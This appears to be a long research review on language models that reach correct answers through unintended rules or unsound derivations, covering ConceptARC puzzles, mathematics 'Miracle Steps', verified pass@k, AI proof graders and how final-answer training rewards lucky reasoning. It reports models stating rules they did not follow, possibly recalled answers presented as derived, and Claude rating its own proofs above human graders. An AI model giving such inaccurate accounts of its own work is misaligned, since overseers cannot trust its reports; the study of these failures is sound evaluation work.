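The researchers checked whether each grid matched the rule the model gave with it. With text input, 98% of o3's grids did, as did 92% of Claude's and 94% of Gemini's. For correct grids, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule and an unintended one can both produce the same grid. Wrong grids are more informative. About half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fit all the examples. Since nearly all of o3's grids matched their rules, most of these must be the grids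 that the unintended rule produces. If o3 had used the intended rule and merely described it badly, it would have got them right.

In a small experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, the researchers tested the reliance on digits more directly by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" and leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers think that models have adapted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. Grids of punctuation marks may also be harder for a model to read.

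A model's rule for a puzzle can change between attempts, so these results don't show that it has one fixed theory of each puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, without Python, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. Claude's odd rule for the middle position came from one attempt, and another might have produced the intended rule. The overall rates were much steadier from run to run.

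### How fair is the comparison with people?

The figure of 7% for people is probably too low, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids. Excluding those rules raises the figure to 8.9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since someone who understood the puzzle can still describe its rule vaguely, but the true figure could be well above 7%.

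Moskvichev and colleagues also collected the rules in a way that favoured people. They excluded 55 of their 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, but nobody applied such a filter to the models. They asked for a rule only after a participant had solved the test, so there is no record of how often people had the right rule but the wrong grid.

People also saw colours rather than digits, so they could not have used Claude's rule for the middle position. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with text. They argue that the text format is still the one to examine, because others have cited high scores on it as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

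In the image results, which give a closer comparison, about 30% of o3's correct grids, 21% of Gemini's and 39% of Claude's still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The percentages for Gemini and Claude are based on only about 30 correct grids each, and all three models could use Python to analyse the images. Still, the text format is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Is an unintended rule an error?

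The researchers do not call unintended rules incorrect. Such a rule fits everything the solver has seen, and Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few of their puzzles have more than one reasonable answer.

Even people who study these puzzles extend them in different ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), by three members of the same team, describes an ARC puzzle with three-by-three grids, where the position of a grey cell decides the colour of its row. One research group wrote a program that makes more grids of this size. Another group's program also makes wider grids, and divides each row into three regions. Both programs fit the original examples. Beger and colleagues tested models' rules on the second group's broader versions of ARC puzzles, and only about 3% passed. They took this as a sign that the broader versions go beyond what a solver could infer from the examples, not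 as a failure of the models.

The clearest lucky successes are therefore the right grids that came with an incorrect rule, one that contradicts the examples. They were 6% to 9% of the models' right grids and 4% of people's. Models and people are much closer on this narrower count, and most of the difference between o3 and people comes from unintended rules.

Whether an unintended rule matters depends on how it will be used. It does no harm to someone who needs only this one correct grid, and the researchers accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable in science, for instance in analyzing protein sequences. But o3's unintended rules matched the designers' answer on only about 55% of test grids, even though these came from the same puzzles as the examples. A user who expected the next grid to follow the same concept would often be wrong.

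### Ten test grids instead of one

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand, which kept the number of test grids small. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates similar puzzles. In November 2026 the team released 1,600 of these puzzles as ConceptARC-100, each with three examples and ten test grids.

Suppose that a wrong rule agrees with the right one on 60% of inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is 0.6ⁿ. Suppose also that a solver with the right rule makes a careless mistake on 10% of grids, so that its chance is 0.9ⁿ:

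| Test grids, all of which must be right | Wrong rule | Right rule with occasional slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |

Passing one test does little to distinguish the two solvers, but a perfect score on ten tests is about 58 times as likely from the solver with the right rule.

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it had had the same independent 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles. Its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, as one would expect if the model found a reliable rule for some and not for others. The researchers did not test the leading closed models, which might do much better.

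Faulty puzzles do not seem to explain the low score. Reviewers found and corrected problems in 6.2% of the puzzles, and a second check of the whole set found 99.75% valid. When Mondorf and colleagues pooled the models' answers, the pool contained right answers to all ten tests on 69% of the puzzles. So on roughly 46% of the puzzles, Qwen failed at least one test even though the pool contained right answers to all ten.

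More tests help only if they give a wrong rule new chances to fail. In one of the original ConceptARC puzzles, about shapes stacked on top of each other, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape by its density, the share of its surrounding rectangle filled with its colour. Shapes under others are partly hidden, so the bottom shape often has the lowest density. The density rule works on the examples and on all three test grids, so here three tests are no better than one. Software that randomly varies the shapes and their arrangement is more likely to produce a grid where such a rule fails, but only if its author lets the relevant feature vary.

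More examples can also help, because they rule out wrong rules before the test begins. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of them. With 24 examples, it fully solved 58%, far more than Qwen. But extra examples also give a model more practice at drawing the grids, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better rules.

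### One failure in ten may be a slip

A perfect score on ten tests is good evidence that a solver has the right rule, but a single failure is weak evidence against it. The solver in the table has the right rule and still fails at least one of the ten tests 65% of the time.

Such slips are common. About 30% of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong grids on text input came with the intended rule. People make them too. Moskvichev and colleagues describe a participant who correctly copied an object into a rectangle but then deleted the original. The share of puzzles on which a model solves all ten tests therefore depends on careful execution as well as understanding. Qwen may have found the right rule on many more than 23% of the puzzles.

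An evaluator could allow one mistake. In the example, this raises the pass rate from 35% to 74% for the solver with the right rule, but only from 0.6% to 4.6% for the one with the wrong rule. The best number of mistakes to allow depends on how often solvers slip, and they probably slip more often on long, detailed grids than on a single cell.

Another way to test for understanding is to have a model use the same rule in several ways. Beger and colleagues asked models to write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, create a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models from early 2026 scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary test grids of 400 ARC puzzles, but they passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and passing five tasks is harder than passing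 one even for a solver that understands the rule.

The five tasks also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equally accurate on the ordinary test, but Gemini passed all five tasks on 58% of the puzzles and Claude on 38%.

Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tried ten new variations of each. The model still failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles. On these 20 puzzles, asking each of the five kinds of question once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind five times did so in 20.2%.

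Beger and colleagues used the programs to check whether wrong answers came from wrong rules. They looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task on the same puzzle. The wrong answer matched the model's program only 21% of the time, so in most of these cases the model was not following the rule it had written. It may have made a mistake in applying that rule, or it may have settled on a different one, since each question began a new conversation.

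In the study of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the models were asked for the rule and the grid in the same answer. This makes it easier to tell a wrong rule from a mistake in applying a sound one. If a wrong grid is exactly what the stated rule produces, the rule is probably at fault. If the rule is sound and the grid departs from it in a few cells, the solver probably applied it incorrectly.

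## Correct mathematics answers from unsound derivations

In ConceptARC, a solver states its rule in a sentence or two. A model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes a page of working, so a grader has many more chances to find a bad step that didn't affect the answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. People then read its solutions to problems from four standard test sets. Of 403 solutions with the correct final answer, they judged 152 (38%) unsound.

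### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed positives into six kinds. The third column groups them by why the answer still came out right:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Why the answer is right | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical coincidence | Cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Coincidence | 22 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Find *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | Harmless slip | 15 |
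| Unverified assumption | Assume that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest area does come from an equilateral triangle | Lucky assumption | 18 |
| Neglected precondition | Divide by *x* without checking that it isn't zero, when *x* turns out to be 2 | Lucky assumption | 34 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Check that *n*² + *n* is even for 1, 2 and 3, and conclude that it always is | Lucky assumption | 21 |
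| Miracle Steps | After confused working, write *x* = 1003 with no justification | Possibly a remembered answer | 21 |

The counts add up to 131, so they do not cover all 152 flawed answers. More than half of them are lucky assumptions, where the model uses a true claim that it should have proved. A solution that divides by *x* may need only one more line, while one that assumes the triangle is equilateral may have skipped the whole problem.

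The form of a question can make it more likely that a wrong derivation will produce the correct answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a question about a probability *m*/*n* may ask for *m* + *n*. If the correct probability is 7/22, a solver who wrongly gets 9/20 will still give the correct answer, 29.

### Did the model remember the answers?

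To find out where the Miracle Steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected 64 of its most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, and for 63% of those where its solution had other kinds of flaw.

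They think memory is a likely contributor, mainly because the other explanations seem weak. The competition problems are hard for this model, which solves fewer than 20% of them at the first attempt even when it writes out its working. The answers are also hard to guess. Sixty-four blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model found the right answer about as often on OlympiadBench, another of the test sets, where some answers are formulas and functions.

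This rules out blind guessing, but an informed guess is still possible. For one problem whose answer is 540, the published part of the model's list begins with 600, 768, 1200, 900 and 1080, and 540 comes eleventh. A model that had memorized the answer would probably have put it near the top. All thirteen published candidates are multiples of 6, so the model seems to have used something in the problem to narrow down what kind of number the answer could be.

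The gap between 83% and 63% doesn't settle the question either. If an answer is easy to guess from the wording, the model is more likely both to include it among 64 candidates and to jump to it after a failed derivation. If the gap comes from the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, 20 percentage points is also only about four problems. Mang and colleagues themselves call the link to memorisation "correlational rather than causal".

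A stronger test would use problems written after the model's training. A model that relied on memory would do much worse on them, while one that made informed guesses would do about as well as before.

### How common are flawed derivations?

The figure of 38% is for one small model. To see whether leading models of 2025 made similar mistakes, Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that Qwen had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each of four models answered each question once, and people checked the reasoning:

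| Model | Correct answers | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose questions on which a bad argument can reach the right answer, so these rates would overstate how often that happens in general. In one of the questions, four points lie on a line in an unstated order, and every model overlooked some of the possible orders.

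Lucky answers cluster in particular questions. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how well AI tutors assess pupils' reasoning, found that two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which a pupil got the right answer through a misconception. An evaluator could therefore find a high or low rate of lucky answers among the same pupils, depending on whether the test included those questions.

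In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 of language models' solutions to contest problems and harder questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing an answer and checking it against only some of the conditions. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's, 21.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 44.1% of those from the much older GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts became more common as problems got harder, rising from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

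Some shortcuts in this sense prove the answer rather than reach it by luck. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. A model estimated their size from the sixth root, then multiplied nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. In another case, a model made a lucky assumption when it asserted a formula for the longest tour through 1,038 points on a circle after checking it only for 4, 6 and 8 points.

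The rates come from a panel of AI judges, which missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but that comparison used a sample chosen to contain many shortcuts. With the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were shortcuts, so the figures for the better models could be too high.

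In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at a smaller set of 154 physics solutions with correct answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining reviews by physicists and AI models, they found an error in 24 solutions (16%), but most were harmless. Eight errors were in a line of reasoning that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the conclusion.

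The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions, about 1%. Part of one question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered that the mute lowers the frequency because the amplitude decreases. The mute does lower it, but the reason is that it adds mass. Whether flawed positives are common in these solutions therefore depends on whether harmless slips count.

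### Why more attempts bring more luck

If a model makes many attempts at a problem, it has many chances to be right by luck. Suppose someone answers an AIME problem by picking a whole number from 0 to 999 at random. One attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the Qwen model trained on final answers had a pass@1024 of about 58%, slightly worse than the random guesser. The model is clearly better than random on a single attempt, but it tends to repeat the same wrong answers. At 1,024 attempts, ordinary pass@k is a very poor measure of whether it can do the mathematics.

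Verified pass@k counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a judge finds the derivation sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives formulas for the ordinary measure and for a verified one called CoT-Pass@K. Suppose that a model makes *n* attempts, of which *r* have the right answer and *v* have both the right answer and sound reasoning. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then:

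pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

verified pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *v*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all fail. If 4 of 64 attempts have the right answer but only one of those 4 has a sound derivation, pass@16 is 69% and verified pass@16 is 25%. For the Qwen model on AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7%, less than half its ordinary pass@1024.

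The verified score depends on the judge's accuracy. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and compared its verdicts with people's on 859 solutions with correct answers. It passed 9 of the 304 flawed solutions (3%) and rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones. The chance that at least one flawed solution passes grows with the number of attempts. If a model produces 20 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, and each has an independent 3% chance of passing, that chance is 46%.

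Other judges are much more lenient. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each. Three AI judges approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. A judge might reasonably treat one odd number as a typing error, but approval also barely changed when the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and left only the answer in its place.

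A small gap between the ordinary and the verified score is therefore hard to interpret. Taşaltı and colleagues found an average gap of 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The newer models may reason more soundly, or they may just get more answers right, since these judges respond mostly to whether the answer is correct.

### A reward for the derivation

Mang and colleagues also tried to remove the flaws through training. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking rubric, which might require a solution to check a condition before relying on it, or to prove that no other answers exist. They trained a second small model to mark solutions with these rubrics, and used its marks as the reward instead of rewarding correct final answers.

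With this reward, verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 62.6% instead of 26.7%, or about 19 of the 30 problems instead of 8. In the researchers' comparison of errors, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The new model wrote longer solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes. In one, it derived the answer correctly and then got a coordinate wrong while checking it.

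The overall improvement in soundness may be smaller than these figures suggest. The comparison leaves out flawed solutions that the rubrics missed and Gemini gave full marks. People checked a sample of the new model's correct answers and found 153 of 457 (33%) unsound, compared with 38% for the model trained on final answers. This count includes Miracle Steps and harmless slips alike, so it would not show a shift from serious flaws to minor ones. The new model also solved more problems, and the additional ones may have been harder to solve rigorously.

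Scoring with rubrics still rewards some bad arguments, as 17.6% of the solutions that the marking model gave ten out of ten were flawed. It is also unclear how much the rubrics contributed, because Mang and colleagues did not compare them with having Gemini score the solutions directly. The experiment compares two rewards, so it does not show whether training on final answers had made the model's reasoning worse than before.

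### Marking whole proofs

In a proof contest, the derivation is the answer. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. They compared models' scores on final-answer problems with their scores for proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which people checked:

| Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
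| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

The gap between the two columns for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a model can be good at finding answers but much worse at justifying them, though GPT-5.5 had no such gap. The columns come from different problems, so the gap is not a count of lucky answers.

Checking proofs by hand is slow, but AI graders can be too generous. Human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, while Claude gave its own proofs 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%.

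A marking scheme can make a grader worse. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that earned 1 point out of 7 from a human grader. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 2.9 across 16 markings without the scheme, but 7 every time with it. Without the scheme, it flagged that the proof asserted a key inequality without deriving it, but with the scheme it called the same step "clear and valid". This is a single case, but rubric rewards may carry the same risk, since a solution might earn marks by mentioning everything in the rubric.

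Telling the grader the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI graders the correct answers to the physics questions, the graders caught an average of 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that they caught more of those with right answers. Comparing answers reveals an error only when the answers differ.

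Graders can also be too strict. In a case from *LemmaBench* (2026), GPT-5 rejected a proof because of one unjustified clause, although it judged the main argument to be correct and independent of that clause. Two other models accepted the proof.

### Changing the numbers

An evaluator can change the numbers and ask again instead of judging the derivation. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* gives the example of pupils who work out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the answer is negative. They get −3, which is right. For (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3 again, but the correct answer is 3.

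As with extra test grids in ConceptARC, new numbers help expose a wrong method only if the method fails on them. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct value, 1/4, and cancelling the shared digit also gives the correct value for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

Mang and colleagues describe a less obvious case. A problem defines a round as three moves: reflect a point in the *x*-axis, shift it up by 2, then reflect it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. The model undid six moves instead of six rounds, which is only two rounds. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same starting point as undoing six.

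Changing the coordinates wouldn't expose this mistake, because with six rounds the model's method gives the right answer for every point. Changing six rounds to nine or twelve wouldn't expose it either. Undoing nine moves takes the point back three rounds, which leads to the same place as going back nine rounds. Seven rounds would expose it, because the method would give (7, −1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

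Changing the numbers in a problem is most useful for catching remembered answers, since the old answer is no longer right, and much less useful for catching lucky assumptions. For example, the triangle with the largest area for a given perimeter is always equilateral, so a model that assumes this without proof will pass every version that changes only the perimeter.

Checking only the final answer also misses harmless slips. *EngTrace* (2025) tests models on engineering problems, each in 15 versions. An automatic check of the arithmetic found a wrong calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. An expert reviewed 189 of these findings and confirmed 171.

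A more drastic change is to make the claim false, as in a MathArena test where models try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. No valid proof exists, so a grader can mark any claimed proof as wrong without following the mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra claimed no proof in its 168 responses to the August 2026 version. It also labelled all 13 of its wrong answers to a set of final-answer questions as guesses. Labelling guesses makes lucky answers easier to spot, but these tests don't show whether the model's proofs of true statements are sound.

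### Proofs that a computer checks

A model can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from the earlier ones. Lean would reject the cancelled sixes, the division by a number that might be zero, and the inference from three cases to all cases. It would accept a Miracle Step only if the model supplied the missing proof.

The computer checks the proof of the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a translation that doesn't exclude division by zero can change what the model has to prove. For MathArena's Lean benchmark, someone experienced in Lean therefore compares each formal statement with the claim in the source paper.

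Formal proof also covers less mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues include only results with concise statements and proofs that someone could reasonably formalise. Even so, the best score on the September 2026 version was 47.2%, by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%, compared with 91.5% on that month's final-answer questions. The two sets contained different problems, but requiring formal proof probably excludes many sound arguments that a model can explain only in ordinary language.

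A valid proof also doesn't show that the model was right about why the result is true. The model may have tried many approaches based on a mistaken guess until one passed the check, and the same guess could mislead it on the next problem.

A failed check is harder to interpret than a passed one. According to *ProofGap* (2026), the original argument or its translation may be wrong, or the system that writes the formal proof may have failed to prove something true. *ProofGap* therefore breaks a written solution into steps and turns each one into a small formal problem, with the assumptions available at that point and the conclusion the step should reach. An evaluator can then see which step failed, but still has to find out whether the step, its translation or the prover is at fault.

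## Whether training on final answers strengthens flawed reasoning

Mang and colleagues' experiment did not show whether training on final answers made their model's reasoning better or worse, and there are reasons to expect either. Such training rewards a lucky derivation as much as a sound one, but it rewards sound derivations more often because they are more likely to reach the right answer.

### One update, step by step

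Most experiments on this question use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out what happens in one update. The model writes several responses to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The trainer then calculates each response's advantage:

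advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the trainer adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one correct response uses sound reasoning and the other cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, both get 1.73. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

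### Which strategies grow

A simple rule describes what many such updates do. Suppose the model has several strategies for a question. Strategy *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the responses and gets the right answer at a rate *s*ᵢ. The average success rate is:

*s̄* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

A response that uses strategy *i* beats the group average by *s*ᵢ − *s̄*, on average. The strategy appears in a share *p*ᵢ of the responses, so together they give it a push of *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*). If the whole push goes into the strategy's share, and *η* is a learning rate that sets the size of the step, then:

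change in *p*ᵢ = *η* × *p*ᵢ × (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)

The changes add up to zero, so the shares still add up to 100%. A strategy's share grows if its success rate is above average and shrinks if it is below average. Dividing by the standard deviation affects only the speed of these changes, because the divisor is the same for every strategy. Whether a strategy's reasoning is sound matters only through its effect on the success rate. Such rules are called replicator dynamics, and Rad and colleagues compare them to natural selection.

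The rule assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed while its share changes. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found some support for this. They sorted a model's solutions to arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems into patterns, then measured how often each pattern worked by having models continue partial solutions that followed it. After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed, so the assumption is approximately true in some cases but doesn't always hold.

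### A lucky heuristic that grows, then shrinks

Suppose a model answers a set of similar questions in three ways:

| Strategy | Share of responses | Success rate | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 5% | 90% | +72 points |
| Lucky heuristic | 35% | 30% | +12 points |
| Everything else | 60% | 5% | −13 points |

The heuristic is right only 30% of the time, but that beats the average success rate of 18%, so training strengthens it. Training strengthens sound reasoning faster, which raises the average. Once the average passes 30%, training begins to weaken the heuristic.

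With small updates, each strategy's share stays proportional to its starting share multiplied by *e* to the power *s*ᵢ*t*, where *t* is training time in units that depend on the learning rate. That gives:

| Time | Sound reasoning | Lucky heuristic | Everything else | Accuracy | Correct answers that are lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 18% | 75% |
| 1.9 | 18% | 40% | 42% | 30% | 47% |
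| 4 | 49% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 19% |
| 6 | 79% | 15% | 6% | 76% | 6% |

Use of the heuristic rises by only about five percentage points before it declines, and the lucky share of correct answers falls from the start. But a developer who stopped training at time 1.9 would have a model that is more accurate and also uses the heuristic more than before.

Real training can go worse than this because the rule describes averages over many responses, and real groups are small. At the start, about 66% of groups of eight contain no sound response (0.95⁸). About 47% of groups contain no sound response but at least one lucky answer, and in those groups the update can only strengthen unsound reasoning.

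The simple rule also leaves out a factor in Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO. An update changes the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, not the probabilities themselves, which favours strategies that are already common. In the example, the heuristic would grow slightly faster than sound reasoning at first because it starts seven times as common, but sound reasoning would still overtake it later.

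A heuristic that works as well as sound reasoning on the training questions is a bigger problem, because training never selects against it. For example, if every training question about the largest triangle has an equilateral answer, a model can simply assume the triangle is equilateral. Under the simple rule, the ratio between the two strategies never changes. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, the strategy that starts out more common eventually takes over.

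### The argument that training favours sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues offer a theorem. Let *c* be the chance that a response's reasoning is sound. Let *α* be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and *β* the chance that unsound reasoning does. Their main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that *α* is greater than *β*. They also assume that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are:

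sound reasoning: (1 − *c*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

unsound reasoning: −*c*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

The top line is positive and the bottom line negative, so each update should make sound reasoning more likely.

The example above satisfies the theorem. In it, *α* is 0.9 and *β* is about 0.14, so sound reasoning has an average advantage of 1.87 and unsound reasoning has an average advantage of −0.10. But the lucky heuristic, which is one kind of unsound reasoning, has an advantage of +0.31. The theorem covers unsound reasoning as a whole, so it allows one kind to grow while the total shrinks.

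Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence can fail. A model may have a bias from its initial training that happens to give right answers, and RLVR could then reinforce that bias. Their theorem also applies only to the training questions.

Rad and colleagues reach the same condition in a different way. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted some of the rewards. As long as good programs received the reward more often than bad ones, accuracy rose, and the errors mostly just slowed the improvement. Accuracy fell when bad programs received it more often.

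Those errors were random, however, whereas a lucky heuristic is rewarded on every question that suits it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on arithmetic tasks in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and found that consistently rewarding certain wrong answers could leave a model stuck at a mediocre level or make its performance collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly points out that a faulty program that passes weak tests will pass them on every attempt, so the error never averages out. In both papers the checker accepts wrong answers, whereas a lucky answer is right, but the effect on training should be similar because a bad method is still reliably rewarded.

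### What Wen and colleagues measured

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem with CoT-Pass@K, their verified version of pass@k. They compared an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version that others had trained by RLVR. With many attempts, the original model matched and even overtook the trained one on ordinary pass@k. Other researchers had concluded from such results that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions sooner. On CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the original model's training data ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the lead on those problems.

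The trained model did not have this advantage on every set of problems. The untrained model soon found sound solutions on two easier sets too, and the trained model was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and checked the reasoning along the way. The share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning began to rise almost at once, and the gains extended to AIME 2024 within 20 steps. But progress was slow. After 180 steps, a substantial fraction of the model's responses still contained flawed reasoning, although it answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly.

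### Two studies in which reasoning did not keep up

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked flawed positives while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct responses stayed near 30%. In three models they examined without further training, the share was between 20% and 40%.

They see flawed positives as a step toward proper solutions. When they grouped questions by how often a model solved them, flawed positives were most common on the questions it rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. A model might therefore find a right answer by a shortcut first and a proper solution later. But the grouping compares different questions at one moment, so it doesn't show that a model goes through both stages on any single question.

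Ding and colleagues then tested this more directly by rewarding flawed positives as if they were wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate on AIME 2024 than one trained in the ordinary way. This is the best evidence here that rewarding lucky answers is harmful, because the two runs differed only in that reward. It also fits the stepping-stone account, since rewarding lucky answers seems to help early in training and hinder later.

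Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. Training on final answers raised its average accuracy on five tests from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions it answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that the model's reasoning did not support. In one response, the reasoning arrived at −11, but the model gave the correct final answer, 10.

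The supported share had risen to about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps before it fell back. A lucky heuristic like the one in the worked example would grow early and decline later, so the supported share would fall first and then rise. Something else probably happened in this model.

### How far the findings fit together

Under the simple rule, the flawed share of correct answers must fall whenever sound reasoning is the most successful strategy. A share that stays at 30% means flawed and sound successes are growing at the same pace. That could happen if the flawed methods work as well as sound ones on the training questions. It could also happen if the model keeps solving new questions by shortcuts while replacing old shortcuts with proper solutions, as the stepping-stone account implies.

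Some of the 30% may also be harmless. Ding and colleagues count a correct response as flawed if any step in it is invalid, even if the error doesn't affect the answer. Such an error doesn't lower the model's reward, so training on final answers doesn't discourage it.

Another study of the same starting model seems to directly contradict Ding and colleagues, though both results may be accurate. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude check about 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flaws in 26% of those with correct answers. After ordinary training on final answers, the figure was 8%. But the check after training used test questions, and the correct answers on a test come disproportionately from its easier problems, where there is less to get wrong. Ding and colleagues followed the training questions and used a different judge.

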